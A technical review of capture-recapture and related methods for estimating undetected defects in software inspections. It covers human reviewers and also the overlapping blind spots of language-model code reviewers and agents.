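*The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) describes a study in which 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany estimated what percentage of the defects in a module of C code they had found. The developers attended one of three training sessions, with ten people in each, and each session used a different module of between 375 and 666 lines. After an introduction to inspection, they checked the module separately using a 27-question checklist, then wrote down their estimates.

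The modules came from working Bosch systems. The author or a very experienced developer had put typical defects into them, preferably ones that had occurred before. When a participant found a real defect that was not on the list, the researchers added it and rechecked everyone's reports. The final totals were 8, 10 and 11 defects.

The implied totals had a median relative error of zero, but a quarter of them were at least 25% too low and another quarter were at least 21% too high. One developer, who normally worked on a different platform, guessed a percentage that was far too low, which produced an extreme overestimate. The developers' experience with C or with the application had no significant effect on their accuracy.

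El Emam and colleagues also tested using these guesses to decide whether to reinspect, under a range of minimum detection rates and limits on remaining defects per thousand lines. Decisions based on the guesses were almost never worse overall than a policy of never reinspecting, and they were much better when the requirements were strict.

These results are surprisingly good for a method that takes almost no effort. In an earlier thesis, Selby similarly found a correlation of 0.79 between the percentage of faults that code readers thought they had found and the percentage they had actually found. But about half the developers' estimated totals were wrong by more than a fifth, so a manager who asks only one reviewer may get an estimate that is off by that much.

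El Emam and colleagues did not apply capture-recapture to the same inspections, so their study can't show which method is better. The spread of the guesses looks roughly similar to the jackknife's errors with four reviewers at NASA, but the comparison is loose because the NASA reviewers read requirements and the Bosch developers read short pieces of code. Code may also be easier to judge. Someone who has worked through a checklist has some idea of how thorough the search was, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a library needs a rule for lost books has no reason to lower the guess when that rule is missing.

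Pressure can also distort guesses, since a team that is behind schedule may claim to have found nearly every defect. El Emam and colleagues replied that people can manipulate objective methods too, and suggested holding reviewers accountable for their estimates. They recommended guesses as a starting point for organisations that had no other basis for the decision, and as an additional input to statistical models.

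### What the first ten years settled

In 2004, Petersson and colleagues reviewed more than ten years of work on capture-recapture in software inspections. Biostatisticians had already developed most of the basic theory, and software researchers had mainly compared estimators. They preferred the jackknife, but the later study with 73 reviewers showed that this preference was provisional.

The review found that experience from actual use was lacking. To encourage it, Petersson and colleagues described an inspection process that specified when a manager would use the estimates to decide what to do next. El-Emam and Laitenberger mention some industrial trials: the early work at Bell Labs, an application in telecommunications projects, and the use of the curve-fitting method at a German insurance company. They saw these as a sign of growing adoption, but five years later the review still called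 for reports from practice. Researchers continued to publish evaluations of the estimators until at least 2017.

Few tests resembled the work a company would use the method for. Some used spelling mistakes or student projects. The NASA documents and Bosch modules were more realistic, but those tests mainly used defects that experimenters had inserted, and no document had more than 29. A real product such as Lauesen and Vinter's can generate hundreds of defect reports.

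## When reviewers share blind spots or divide the work

Capture-recapture estimates are often too low, partly because some defects are easier to find than others. Shared training or a division of work can also make the overlap between reviewers' lists a poor guide to how many defects they both missed. Two people with the same training may overlook the same missing rule, and two people who have divided the work may hardly ever report the same defect.

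### Influence, common training and divided work

Reviewers can influence each other even if each keeps a separate list. If A mentions to B that the library's requirements have no rule for lost books, B will probably report this too. The overlap grows although B hasn't searched the document any better, so the estimate of undetected defects is too low. If B instead leaves out everything A has already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

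In *Inspecções de software usando modelos de captura-recaptura na estimação de falhas*, Alpizar-Jara, Infante and Martins looked for traces of such influence in inspection data, using biologists' models for animals that become easier or harder to catch after their first capture. Other researchers had left these models out because reviewers have no natural order, but the three argued that one could order reviewers by ability. A good fit would then suggest that the reviewers were not independent. They tried the models on data from a Swedish experiment in which 27 students inspected a taxi management system with 37 known defects and together found 33. Models of this type were among those selected for most of the 16 arrangements of the data they tried.

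This is weak evidence of influence. A defect that one reviewer has found is more likely to be easy to find, so other reviewers will find it more often even if nobody talked. The estimates also depended heavily on the order of the students. With all 27 students in their published order, the estimate was 47 defects. When they were ordered from fewest defects found to most, it was 33, with a 95% confidence interval from 33 to 33, although four defects remained undetected.

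Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same things because they learned the same methods. This makes the estimate too low, as in the earlier example of the ten missing rules that neither A nor B knew enough to notice.

Dividing the work has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Suppose a document contains 20 omissions and 20 contradictions. Reviewer A looks mainly for omissions and finds 70% of them but only 10% of the contradictions, while reviewer B does the reverse. Each finds 16 defects on average, but only about 3 of these are found by both. The Lincoln-Petersen formula then gives a total of about 91 defects instead of 40, and about 62 undetected defects instead of 11. Estimating omissions and contradictions separately would correct the error on average, but the lists would be so short that nearly a quarter of the time A and B would have no omission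 in common.

### Dependence as an odds ratio

A single number, the odds ratio, can describe how strongly two reviewers' findings are linked. El-Emam and Laitenberger use it to derive the two-reviewer formula. In the earlier example, B found 8 of A's 20 defects and missed 12, so the odds that B found one of them were 8 to 12. Of the defects A missed, B found 8 and missed an unknown number u, so the odds there were 8 to u. The odds ratio divides the first odds by the second:

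(8/12) / (8/u) = u/12

The number of defects that neither reviewer found is therefore 12 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Share of A's defects that B found | Share of the defects A missed that B found | Remaining defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 57% | 6 | 34 |
| 1 (independent) | 40% | 40% | 12 | 40 |
| 3 | 40% | 18% | 36 | 64 |

An odds ratio of 3 is not extreme. In the earlier example with 20 easy and 20 hard defects, any two reviewers have an odds ratio of about 3.3 even if neither influences the other. In the divided-work example, the ratio is about 0.17.

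The odds ratio can't be estimated from the two lists. They provide three counts (8 shared defects, 12 found only by A and 8 found only by B), but there are four unknowns, which are the total, each reviewer's detection rate and the odds ratio. For any assumed ratio, some values of the other three unknowns match the counts exactly. A longer document doesn't help. With counts of 80, 120 and 80, the remainder would be 60, 120 or 360 for the same three ratios. A manager could still choose a plausible range for the ratio and report the remainder as 6 to 36, but the ratio's range would have to come from knowledge of the reviewers.

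Checking how well the data fit a model doesn't solve the problem. *Robust estimations of fault content with capture–recapture and detection profile estimators* describes an attempt to choose the best estimator for each inspection by testing whether the lists matched the estimator's theoretical distribution. In data from two inspection experiments, estimators that matched more closely were not more accurate. Taking the mean or median of several estimates gave the most stable results, but this can't correct for a blind spot that makes all the estimates too low, as it can for one wild estimate.

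### Estimators that do not assume independence

Ebrahimi (1997), in *On the statistical analysis of the number of errors remaining*, proposed an estimator of the errors left in a design document that does not require reviewers to detect defects independently. Without independence, two reviewers' individual detection rates are not enough to calculate how often both miss a defect, so the model needs a separate probability for each outcome: both find the defect, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.

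Maximum likelihood estimates are the total and the probabilities that would make the observed lists most likely. If the four probabilities can take any values, the estimated number of undetected defects is always zero. For the lists of 20 and 16 defects, the estimated total would be 28, the number already found. An estimator that drops the independence assumption therefore needs some other restriction.

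Ebrahimi's method uses a likelihood function with a smoothing parameter. Such a parameter generally keeps estimated probabilities from following sparse counts too closely, so the estimate depends partly on the amount of smoothing. The method replaces the assumption that reviewers are independent with one about how the probabilities behave, which is harder to judge from knowing the reviewers than independence is. Briand and colleagues left the estimator out of their test on NASA documents because they tested only estimators from biology, so their results don't show whether it would have done better.

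*Bayesian capture-recapture methods for error detection and estimation of population size* (Basu and Ebrahimi, 2001) later allowed for both dependence between reviewers and defects that differ in how easy they are to find. A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each total is before anyone sees the lists, and then updates it with the data. If the lists don't determine the odds ratio, much of the estimate has to come from the prior.

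*Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2005) replaces the assumption that reviewers work independently with a matrix of correlations between them. In a numerical analysis, this method did better than models that assume independence. But the correlation between two reviewers depends on how many defects both missed. For A and B, it is −0.17 if 6 defects remain, 0 if 12 remain and 0.23 if 36 remain. A manager who knew the correlation could calculate how many defects remain, but the two reviewers' defect lists aren't enough to determine it.

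### Giving each reviewer a role

Some organisations deliberately give reviewers different tasks. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the point of view of someone who will later work with the document. The reviewer acting as a tester writes tests for every requirement, the one acting as a developer sketches a design, and the one acting as a user drafts a manual. The tester's instructions include checking whether the document gives enough information to write each test, and whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. This approach can help reveal omissions, because someone writing the manual page on returning library books may wonder what happens to lost ones.

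Basili, Green and colleagues tested the technique in the two NASA experiments that supplied Briand and colleagues' data (*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*). Each professional, working alone, first read two documents in the usual way, then learned one of the three roles and used it on two others. The researchers then simulated every possible team of three by merging the readers' defect lists, with one reader from each role in the perspective-based teams. In the table, the generic documents are those for the cash machine and the parking garage.

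| Experiment and documents | Found by three usual readers | Found by three readers with different roles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, generic | 44.3% | 52.9% | 0.066 |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.434 |
| 1995, generic | 48.2% | 62.4% | 0.0007 |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% | 0.039 |

Teams with assigned roles found more defects in every comparison, though the difference for the NASA documents in 1994 was negligible. Because everyone used the usual technique first, some of the gain may have come from practice.

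The gain also need not mean that the roles led readers to different defects. On the generic documents in 1995, an individual reader found 24.6% of the defects with the usual technique and 32.1% with a role. Three independent readers would together find about 57% at the first rate and 69% at the second, a rise of 12 percentage points. The actual rise was 14 points, so each reader finding more defects could explain most of it.

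If assigned roles do reduce the overlap, they lengthen the merged list of defects but distort the estimate of how many remain. A formula that assumes independence gives a higher estimate when there is less overlap, so the better the roles divide the work, the more it overestimates the number of undetected defects.

In the NASA experiments, however, the roles did not divide the work that thoroughly. On the generic documents in 1995, teams with roles found 62% of the defects, while independent readers with the same individual detection rates would have found 69%. The reviewers' findings therefore overlapped more than chance would produce, and an estimate that assumed independence would probably have been too low. Basili and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which reviewers who concentrated on one class of defect were no worse at finding the others.

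Other studies also suggest that roles have a modest effect. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin found no significant difference between the defects found from the three perspectives, and concluded that combining perspectives may find no more defects than using one. In *Investigating the impact of reading techniques* (2000), Freimut and colleagues compared a scenario-based technique with checklists in a large experiment with students in Vienna. The choice of technique had little effect on the accuracy of the estimates. The conflict exists in principle, but these reading techniques may not separate reviewers enough for it to matter. These findings would not apply to a strict division in which one reviewer checks only security and another only wording.

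### Agreement and acceptance among AI agents

The same problem arises when several AI agents search for something and a human checks only what they pass on. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) worked out what each kind of evidence can establish about the items the agents miss. The limits they found hold even with unlimited data, and chance adds further uncertainty when data are limited.

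In their example, a conference receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers each nominate papers, and human experts read the 200 that at least one of them nominated and accept 120. Recall, the share of all acceptable papers that the AI reviewers nominated, depends on how many of the other 800 papers the experts would have accepted.

Agreement between the AI reviewers doesn't tell us their recall, or even whether their nominations are any good. Suppose all three rely on how polished the writing is, and experts would accept 60% of the polished papers. Any verdict based on polish alone is then wrong for at least 40% of these papers, however many reviewers there are. The nominations would be the same if the experts accepted all the polished papers or none of them. Statistical methods can estimate error rates from agreement alone, but only by assuming that the reviewers are agreeing about acceptability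 rather than polish.

The experts found 120 of the 200 nominated papers acceptable, or 60%. Their decisions don't show how many of the 800 papers that nobody nominated are acceptable. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 13% (120 out of 920), if all of those are acceptable, to 100%, if none are.

### What overlap adds

The overlap between reviewers' nominations narrows this range. Of the 120 accepted papers, each AI reviewer nominated 30 that neither of the others did, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated 12. Among the papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone found 30 acceptable ones, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found 6. If reviewers 1 and 2 nominated acceptable papers independently within this group, they would both have missed 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 of them.

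Chang and Zhang assume only positive dependence, meaning an odds ratio of at least 1, rather than independence. Under this assumption, the AI reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers, so their recall is at most 120 out of 270, or 44%. The full range for recall is 13% to 44%. Chao's estimator also gives 150 for these counts. The first-order jackknife, which most evaluations recommended for inspections, gives only 60, which is far too low if positive dependence holds.

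The assumption is often reasonable. It holds if papers differ only in how easy they are to recognise, every reviewer is more likely to nominate the easier ones, and nothing else links the reviewers. It can fail if one reviewer specialises in biology and another in physics, because they will then nominate few of the same papers even if each covers its own field well. In that case, Chang and Zhang recommend applying the bound within each field.

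A third reviewer lets us measure the odds ratio of reviewers 1 and 2 only among the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 nominated, because only there can we count the papers that both of the others missed. That ratio is 12 × 30 / (6 × 6) = 10. The same ratio among the papers reviewer 3 did not nominate would mean 1,500 missed papers, but only 800 are left. The link between reviewers 1 and 2 must therefore be weaker there, though we can't tell from the lists how much weaker. Any ratio from 1 to about 5.3 is possible, which corresponds to between 150 and 800 missed papers.

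Under positive dependence, overlap can show that the reviewers missed many acceptable papers but not that they missed few. If all three had nominated the same 120 acceptable papers, the minimum number missed would be zero and the range for recall would again be 13% to 100%. The reviewers may have found everything, or they may all have overlooked the same kind of paper. An acceptable paper that none of them would nominate does not change the observed counts and is consistent with positive dependence, so the data cannot rule out hundreds of such papers.

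Accounts of capture-recapture usually treat large and small overlaps between reviewers' findings as equally informative. *Robust estimations of fault content with capture–recapture and detection profile estimators*, for example, states that reviewers who find the same faults have probably covered most of them. That follows if the reviewers are independent, but not if they may share a blind spot. A small overlap between similar reviewers is therefore a reason for a manager to have the document inspected again, but a large overlap is not a reason to pass it.

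### One more agent, or an audit?

Overlap also limits what another agent of the same kind can add. Chang and Zhang show that if the agents are interchangeable, the next one will find, on average, at most as many new items as an existing agent finds that the others miss. In the example, 90 accepted papers were nominated by only one reviewer, or 30 per reviewer, so a fourth reviewer would add at most 30 on average. This is because the fourth reviewer should find as many papers missed by reviewers 1 and 2 as reviewer 3 did, but some of those will already be on reviewer 3's list.

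This bound can help decide whether to pay for another agent, but a small gain doesn't mean that few defects remain. In the earlier example, five reviewers with 12 singletons give a limit of 12/5, or 2.4 new defects. Their lists could have come from a document with 10 undetected defects or from one with 25, and a sixth reviewer like the others would find about 1.9 new defects in either. The bound also doesn't apply to a different kind of agent, which might notice defects that all the others overlook.

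Someone has to check items that none of the agents nominated to determine recall without assumptions about the agents. In the example, the experts would read a random sample of the 800 remaining papers. A sample of 192 is enough to estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler general formula, would require 473. The required sample size does not depend on the number of agents.

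If the experts found 36 acceptable papers in the sample, they would estimate that the agents had missed 150 papers, with a range of 100 to 200, which would put recall between 38% and 55%. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that the agents had missed no more than 10, which would put recall at 92% or higher. Finding none would also show that the assumption of positive dependence was wrong.

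Chang and Zhang suppose that the conference can pay for 200 more expert reviews. The audit would use nearly all of them and, under positive dependence, would find at least 36 acceptable papers on average, more than the 30 that a fourth AI reviewer could add. The fourth reviewer could still be much cheaper, because the experts would read only its new nominations.

A document inspection has no equivalent of the 800 remaining papers. An organisation can have an expert thoroughly search randomly chosen pages, which gives a fair check for contradictions and wrong statements on those pages. But it can't randomly sample possible omissions, because there is no list of all the rules a document might lack.

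## How far language-model reviewers overlap

Running several language models on the same code, or one model several times, is an inexpensive form of N-fold inspection. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a language model serves as the moderator, merging several separate reviews of a code change into one report that contains more of the true defects than a single review does. Several studies from 2026 show how often separate runs miss the same defects.

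### One model, four runs

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 known security vulnerabilities from eight open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the download tool curl. For each vulnerability, each model received the files that contained it but no hint of what was wrong. The model searched the files in four separate runs without a briefing and four with a short briefing on how the component worked and where outside data entered it. A run could report at most five findings, and further calls to a model discarded the weak ones. Another model, given the answers, counted a finding only if it identified the same code, cause, attack condition and consequence as the known vulnerability.

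Each model found 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities in four runs than in one. Chance had a large influence on which vulnerabilities a run found. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability, it missed the same vulnerability in at least one of the four runs.

On average, one run found about 36% of the vulnerabilities, close to the rate of a single student team in the railway study. Four runs together found about 53%. Four independent runs with the same detection rates would have found about 80%, so the runs found the same vulnerabilities far more often than independent runs would.

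Repeated runs of a language model overlap partly because some vulnerabilities are harder than others for every model. A supplement to *HoF-Bench* shows that this isn't the only reason. Its simplest statistical model gives every scanner a strength and every vulnerability a difficulty, and treats the four runs as independent coin flips whose chance of success depends on these two numbers. The real runs were more alike than this predicts, and a version that lets a scanner's runs on the same vulnerability succeed or fail together fitted the data much better. Each language model therefore seems to have its own strengths and blind spots.

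The choice between repeating a model and adding another depends on how much the model's chance of finding a vulnerability varies from one vulnerability to the next. Suppose the chance averages 50%. If it is 50% for every vulnerability, four independent runs miss about 6% of them. If it is 90% for half of them and 10% for the other half, four runs miss about 33%. A fifth run would find few of those, but a model that tends to miss different vulnerabilities might find many.

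Runs vary less when the defects are easy to recognise. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models each scan ten small JavaScript programs five times. The known vulnerabilities were those found by Snyk's commercial security scanner. When a configuration found one of these in any run, it found it in all five runs 85% of the time. In *HoF-Bench*, which used four runs on larger and more complicated software, the figure was 38%.

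### Four runs of one model or one run of four

In *HoF-Bench*, one run from each of the four leading models found an expected total of 68 vulnerabilities, while four runs of the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65. The gain from using different models is small, and Simecek and colleagues picked the four models after seeing the results.

Comparing a mix of models with the best single model understates the benefit to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. With the briefing, four runs of each of the leading models found 65, 62, 58 and 56 vulnerabilities, or about 60 on average, so using all four models would find about eight more than picking one at random. Mixing can also save money. Twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while the four runs of GPT-5.6 luna cost $128.

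The ten models were still far from independent. If they had been independent, with the same detection rates over four runs, we would expect no vulnerability to be found by all ten or missed by all ten. With the briefing, all ten found 21 vulnerabilities and all ten missed 11. Without it, all ten missed 16. Nine of the 11 missed with the briefing were in C programs, where Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence often lies outside the files the model receives.

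Adding another model may help no more than running the same model again if both have to answer the same narrow question. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that turns past security fixes into rules, lists the places in a program where a rule might apply, and asks a language model to judge each place. In a test on Pillow, an image-handling library, a single run of the small model GPT-5 mini reported 78% of the places that GPT-5.5 reported, close to the 79% overlap between two runs of GPT-5 mini. Ten runs of GPT-5 mini covered at least 97% of what each of three other OpenAI models reported. The models had little opportunity to search differently because the system gave them the list of places to judge.

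### Vulnerabilities that AI had already found

Everyone who wrote *HoF-Bench* worked for or with AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities. AISLE's systems had first found all 95 vulnerabilities in the benchmark, so AI can find even the 11 that all ten small models missed. In ordinary software, the share of vulnerabilities that every model misses is probably higher. The models also received the right files, so they didn't have to search the whole project.

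*PROBE* (2026) avoids both advantages. It asks coding agents to search whole projects and checks their reports against the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. The best of ten models found 20.8% of these. A panel of model judges found that most of the other reports also described real bugs. The models tended to find local mistakes such as a wrong comparison, while the maintainers had more often fixed incomplete handling of input and errors in the parts of a program that other programs use. A benchmark made only of bugs that models found would contain few of the bugs they tend to overlook.

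Wu and colleagues also ran five scanning setups on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, which contained 64 vulnerabilities that the maintainers later disclosed. The best setup found 33, and all five together found 43. All five missed the other 21, four of which were in files that none of the tools could read.

Some blind spots are specific to one model. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), GPT-5.5 read a file three times and reported nothing, although the file contained a well-known dangerous function call. Both models in the study missed other defects, including mistakes in business logic. Finding some of them required knowing which data fields the company treats as internal, and the code doesn't contain that information. The library's missing rule for lost books is hard to notice for the same reason, and another model with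 the same files would have no advantage in finding it.

### Eighteen code reviews by one team

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) used reviews from a software team's daily work instead of a benchmark. Two to four models separately reviewed each of 18 pieces of work. A person then compared their reports with the code and confirmed 154 defects. Of these, 87 were found by only one model, 43 by two, 10 by three and 14 by four.

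Each model found between 47% and 64% of the confirmed defects in the work it reviewed, except for one weak model that the team stopped using. The true detection rates are probably lower, because the models themselves found almost all of the confirmed defects.

This also explains why Stone reports that all five providers' models together found 100% of the confirmed defects. That figure is true by definition, however many defects the models missed, as Stone acknowledges in milder terms. One provider's models found 34% on average, and two providers' found 57%. These lower figures make a second provider look more valuable than it was, because no provider reviewed all the work. The model Kimi found 47 of the 100 defects in the code it reviewed, but the calculation divides 47 by all 154 confirmed defects.

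Stone takes the low overlap between models as a sign that they have different blind spots. A typical pair shared about 37% of the defects on their merged list. As with the student teams, low overlap is weak evidence of different blind spots, because even two independent reviewers who each find half of the defects would share only a third of their merged list.

Chao's estimator gives a rough idea of how many defects no model found. With 87 defects found by exactly one model and 43 found by exactly two, 87²/(2 × 43) is 88. The factor (t − 1)/t, where t is the number of reviewers, reduces this to 44 if every piece of work had two reviewers and to 66 if every piece had four. Since the estimator is a lower bound, the models together probably missed at least 44 to 66 defects and found at most 70% to 78% of the total.

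The calculation is rough because it pools work with different numbers of reviewers. When two models found a defect, they may have been the only reviewers or half of a group of four. Suppose the work with two reviewers supplied 60 of the singletons and 15 of the defects found by two, and the work with four reviewers supplied the rest. Separate estimates for the two sets of work would be 60 and about 10, and their total of 70 is above the pooled range. The models also differed in ability, and one of the reviewers was a Claude model that had helped draft the lists of confirmed defects.

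### Do different providers count as independent?

Stone recommends using models from different companies, on the assumption that their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Adding a second company's model may therefore provide less independence as models improve.

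Later work expresses the loss as a number of "effective votes". If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their combined vote is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The average across all 21 judges was 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models judging how sentences relate to each other were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes.

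These figures apply to panels that vote. A merged list of defects includes any defect that one model notices, even if twenty others miss it. Correlated errors therefore harm a search for defects less than they harm a vote on whether a reported defect is real, but they still lower a capture-recapture estimate.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers vary more than language models do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models that assessed papers on microbes and cancer named much the same limitations, while human experts named different, complementary ones. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote on a security mailing list that separate groups using language models were reporting the same vulnerabilities before these became public. Such duplicates suggest that language models are good at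 finding the same vulnerabilities, but they can't show whether the models also miss the same ones, because a vulnerability that everyone misses is never reported.

Using models from different providers is therefore better than using one provider, but their reviews can't be treated as independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with about 37% for Stone's pairs of different models. The two studies used different material, so the size of the difference means little, but *HoF-Bench* found a difference in the same direction.

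### Ten reviewers and a flaw that did not exist

A defect reported by several models still needs checking, because they can all be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an example from a search for vulnerabilities in OpenSSL. The agents suspected a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the program responds. Ten agents assigned to check the claim, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, all confirmed it. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program responded identically to the two wrong keys the agent tried, so an attacker would have learned nothing.

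The ten reviewers had all made the same false assumption about what happens after the program accepts a message's padding. They hadn't discovered the flaw separately, because each started from someone else's claim. Still, their agreement was no better evidence than a single careful reader could have provided, and one experiment outweighed it.

Separate runs can also produce the same false report without any prompting. In one of Snyk's test programs, a function builds a database query from a user's input, which normally allows an attack called SQL injection. This function only prints the query and never sends it to a database, but all 25 runs by Claude models still reported SQL injection. In another program, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's own scanner had missed and that was probably real, so the number of runs that agreed could not distinguish the false report from the probably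 real one.

Reviewers can also be wrong when they all reject a defect. Agarwal reports that agents dismissed a flaw in the colour-management library lcms2 because an attacker would need a file of at least 174 megabytes. Another agent, told to look for ways to exploit the flaw, found one that needed a file of only 4.8 kilobytes. A panel that keeps only the defects most members accept would have discarded this flaw.

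False reports that appear in only one run raise a capture-recapture estimate, as they do with human reviewers. In Snyk's test, 80 of the 161 reports that did not match a known vulnerability appeared in only one of five runs. Those 80 alone would add 64 defects to the first-order jackknife estimate. Some of them may have been real, but someone has to check each one before an estimate is meaningful.

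### What extra readings buy

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both the benefit of repeated reviews and the false reports they produced. The programs under review were short Python programs written by a small Claude model. The 110 defective programs passed the tests that the reviewing models could see but failed hidden ones, while another 150 programs passed both sets. A program counted as flagged if a model reported any serious problem in it, even one unrelated to the actual defect.

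| Readings of each program | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty by three model families | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs, and eight readings nearly tripled that rate. Twenty readings by three model families flagged 20 more defective programs than eight readings by one family, but also 30 more correct ones. After forty readings by six families, 32 of the 110 defective programs were still unflagged.

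Repeated readings help only if they vary. One model ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from the output. Its verdict changed between readings for 3 of the 110 defective programs, and further readings added almost nothing. Dong could not tell whether the setting or the model was responsible.

Better instructions may achieve more than extra readings. Dong added one sentence telling the model to look for what the visible tests did not cover. In a single reading of 56 of the defective programs, the model then flagged 25, up from 10. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Kantorowitz and colleagues saw something similar when an instructor forgot to tell students to look for missing information.

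Many of the missed defects came from gaps in the programs' specifications. Models from the first three families flagged 53 of the defective programs and missed 57. For 44 of the 57, two model raters agreed that the specification did not say what the program should do in the case where it failed, so a reviewer could only have guessed what the hidden tests expected. The raters judged this after the results were known, and one of them was the agent that had run the study, so the exact share is uncertain.

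### Estimates and known totals

No published study appears to have tested capture-recapture on reviews by language models where the true number of defects was known. Wu and colleagues came closest, running their system ten times in the same way on an old version of Pillow. Together, the runs reported 243 places in the code, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. Chao's estimator gave a total of about 302, so the ten runs seemed to have found 80%.

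That version of Pillow also contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, and the ten runs found 4 of them. Of the 21, 16 never reached the language model, because the system's rules did not pick out the right place in the code or an automatic filter removed it. Wu and colleagues point out that the 302 are the places their system could report, many of which may not be vulnerabilities. Reading the 80% as the share of vulnerabilities found would therefore greatly overstate how many the runs caught.

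Dong's results allow a proper test of capture-recapture estimates, although Dong did not run one. Eight readings by one model flagged 33 of the 110 defective programs. The eighth reading added 1.93 percentage points on average, or about 2.1 programs. Since this is the average number lost by leaving out one reading, multiplying it by eight gives 17 singletons, programs that only one reading flagged. The first-order jackknife then estimates 33 + 17 × 7/8, or about 48 defective programs, compared with the actual 110. M0, which treats all defects as equally hard to find, gives only 34. Even the second-order jackknife can't exceed 61.

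The jackknife's relative error is −56%, far worse than its typical error with four or more professionals at NASA. Its estimate of 48 was also below the 78 that the six model families eventually flagged. Repeated readings by one model mainly show how much more that model would find if it kept reading.

The published averages from *HoF-Bench* also suggest that these estimators would undercount. Four runs of an average model found about 50 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and M0 would estimate the total at 51. The averages imply that at most about a third of the vulnerabilities a model found turned up in only one run, so the first-order jackknife would estimate no more than about 63.

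Using ten different models as the reviewers brings M0's estimate closer to the true total, mainly because together they found many more vulnerabilities. With the briefing, they found 84, and M0 would estimate a total of 84, missing the 11 that remained. An estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others would give a higher total if many of the 84 were each found by only one model.

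## Whether the missing work of an agent can be estimated this way

So far, language models have reviewed programs that already existed. When an agent does a job itself and reports that it has finished, it may have left something out. An omission is an item that the task required and the result lacks, such as a document the agent didn't retrieve or a line of code it didn't change. As with a requirements document, finding an omission requires knowing something about what should be there.

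### Three kinds of task

Some tasks come with a complete list of requirements, and checking each one takes less work than estimating from overlap and gives a more certain answer. The specification for the noise-location system, for example, had 107 numbered requirements, so a reviewer can check whether an agent has implemented each of them. The reviewer may misjudge an item, but won't miss a listed requirement because nobody thought of it.

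Naming the item to check can also make a reviewer much more likely to notice a problem. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, had two language models audit the logs of a simulated trading agent. In 60 logs that each contained two rule violations, one model reported a particular violation 30% of the time and the other 32%. When the instructions named the rule, the rates rose to 83% and 93%. Xue doesn't report whether false findings rose too.

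Capture-recapture fits best when the task is to find every member of a definite set that nobody has listed, such as the calls to a function in a program, the documents in an archive that mention a contract, or the customer records with an expired address. Each item either belongs to the set or doesn't, and two searchers can match their finds by line or record number.

In a third group of tasks, nobody has stated the requirements. If a library asks an agent to "build a lending system", reviewers may disagree about whether a missing rule for lost books, telephone renewal option or second-language version is a defect or a matter of taste. An imaginative reviewer can always add a wish that nobody else has listed. Each such wish is a singleton and raises the estimate, although the agent's work is no worse.

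A written definition of a defect can help. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes two people who used a shared guide to defects to review the same 80 computer-generated test conversations with an ordering agent. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. The two-reviewer formula gives about 17 defective conversations, one more than the 16 they flagged between them, with a 95% interval from 16 to 25. The calculation makes sense because the guide defined what to count, but the estimate can't include defects that the guide left out.

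### Counting the calls of a function

Suppose an agent is asked to replace every call to an outdated function in a program, and reports that it has finished. Two other agents separately search the original program for these calls. One lists 40 and the other 36, with 32 on both lists. Together they found 44, and the formula gives an estimated total of 40 × 36 / 32 = 45. The 95% interval runs from 44 to 49, which is narrow because the lists overlap so much. If the first agent replaced only 38 of the 44 calls, it missed at least 6, and there is probably one more call that neither search found.

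Now suppose the program also calls the function indirectly in 10 places. A text search for the function's name can't find these calls, because the program assembles the name from pieces while it runs. The two lists stay the same, and so does the estimate of 45. The true total is now 55, well outside the interval. By the estimate, the searchers found 98% of the calls, but they actually found only 80%.

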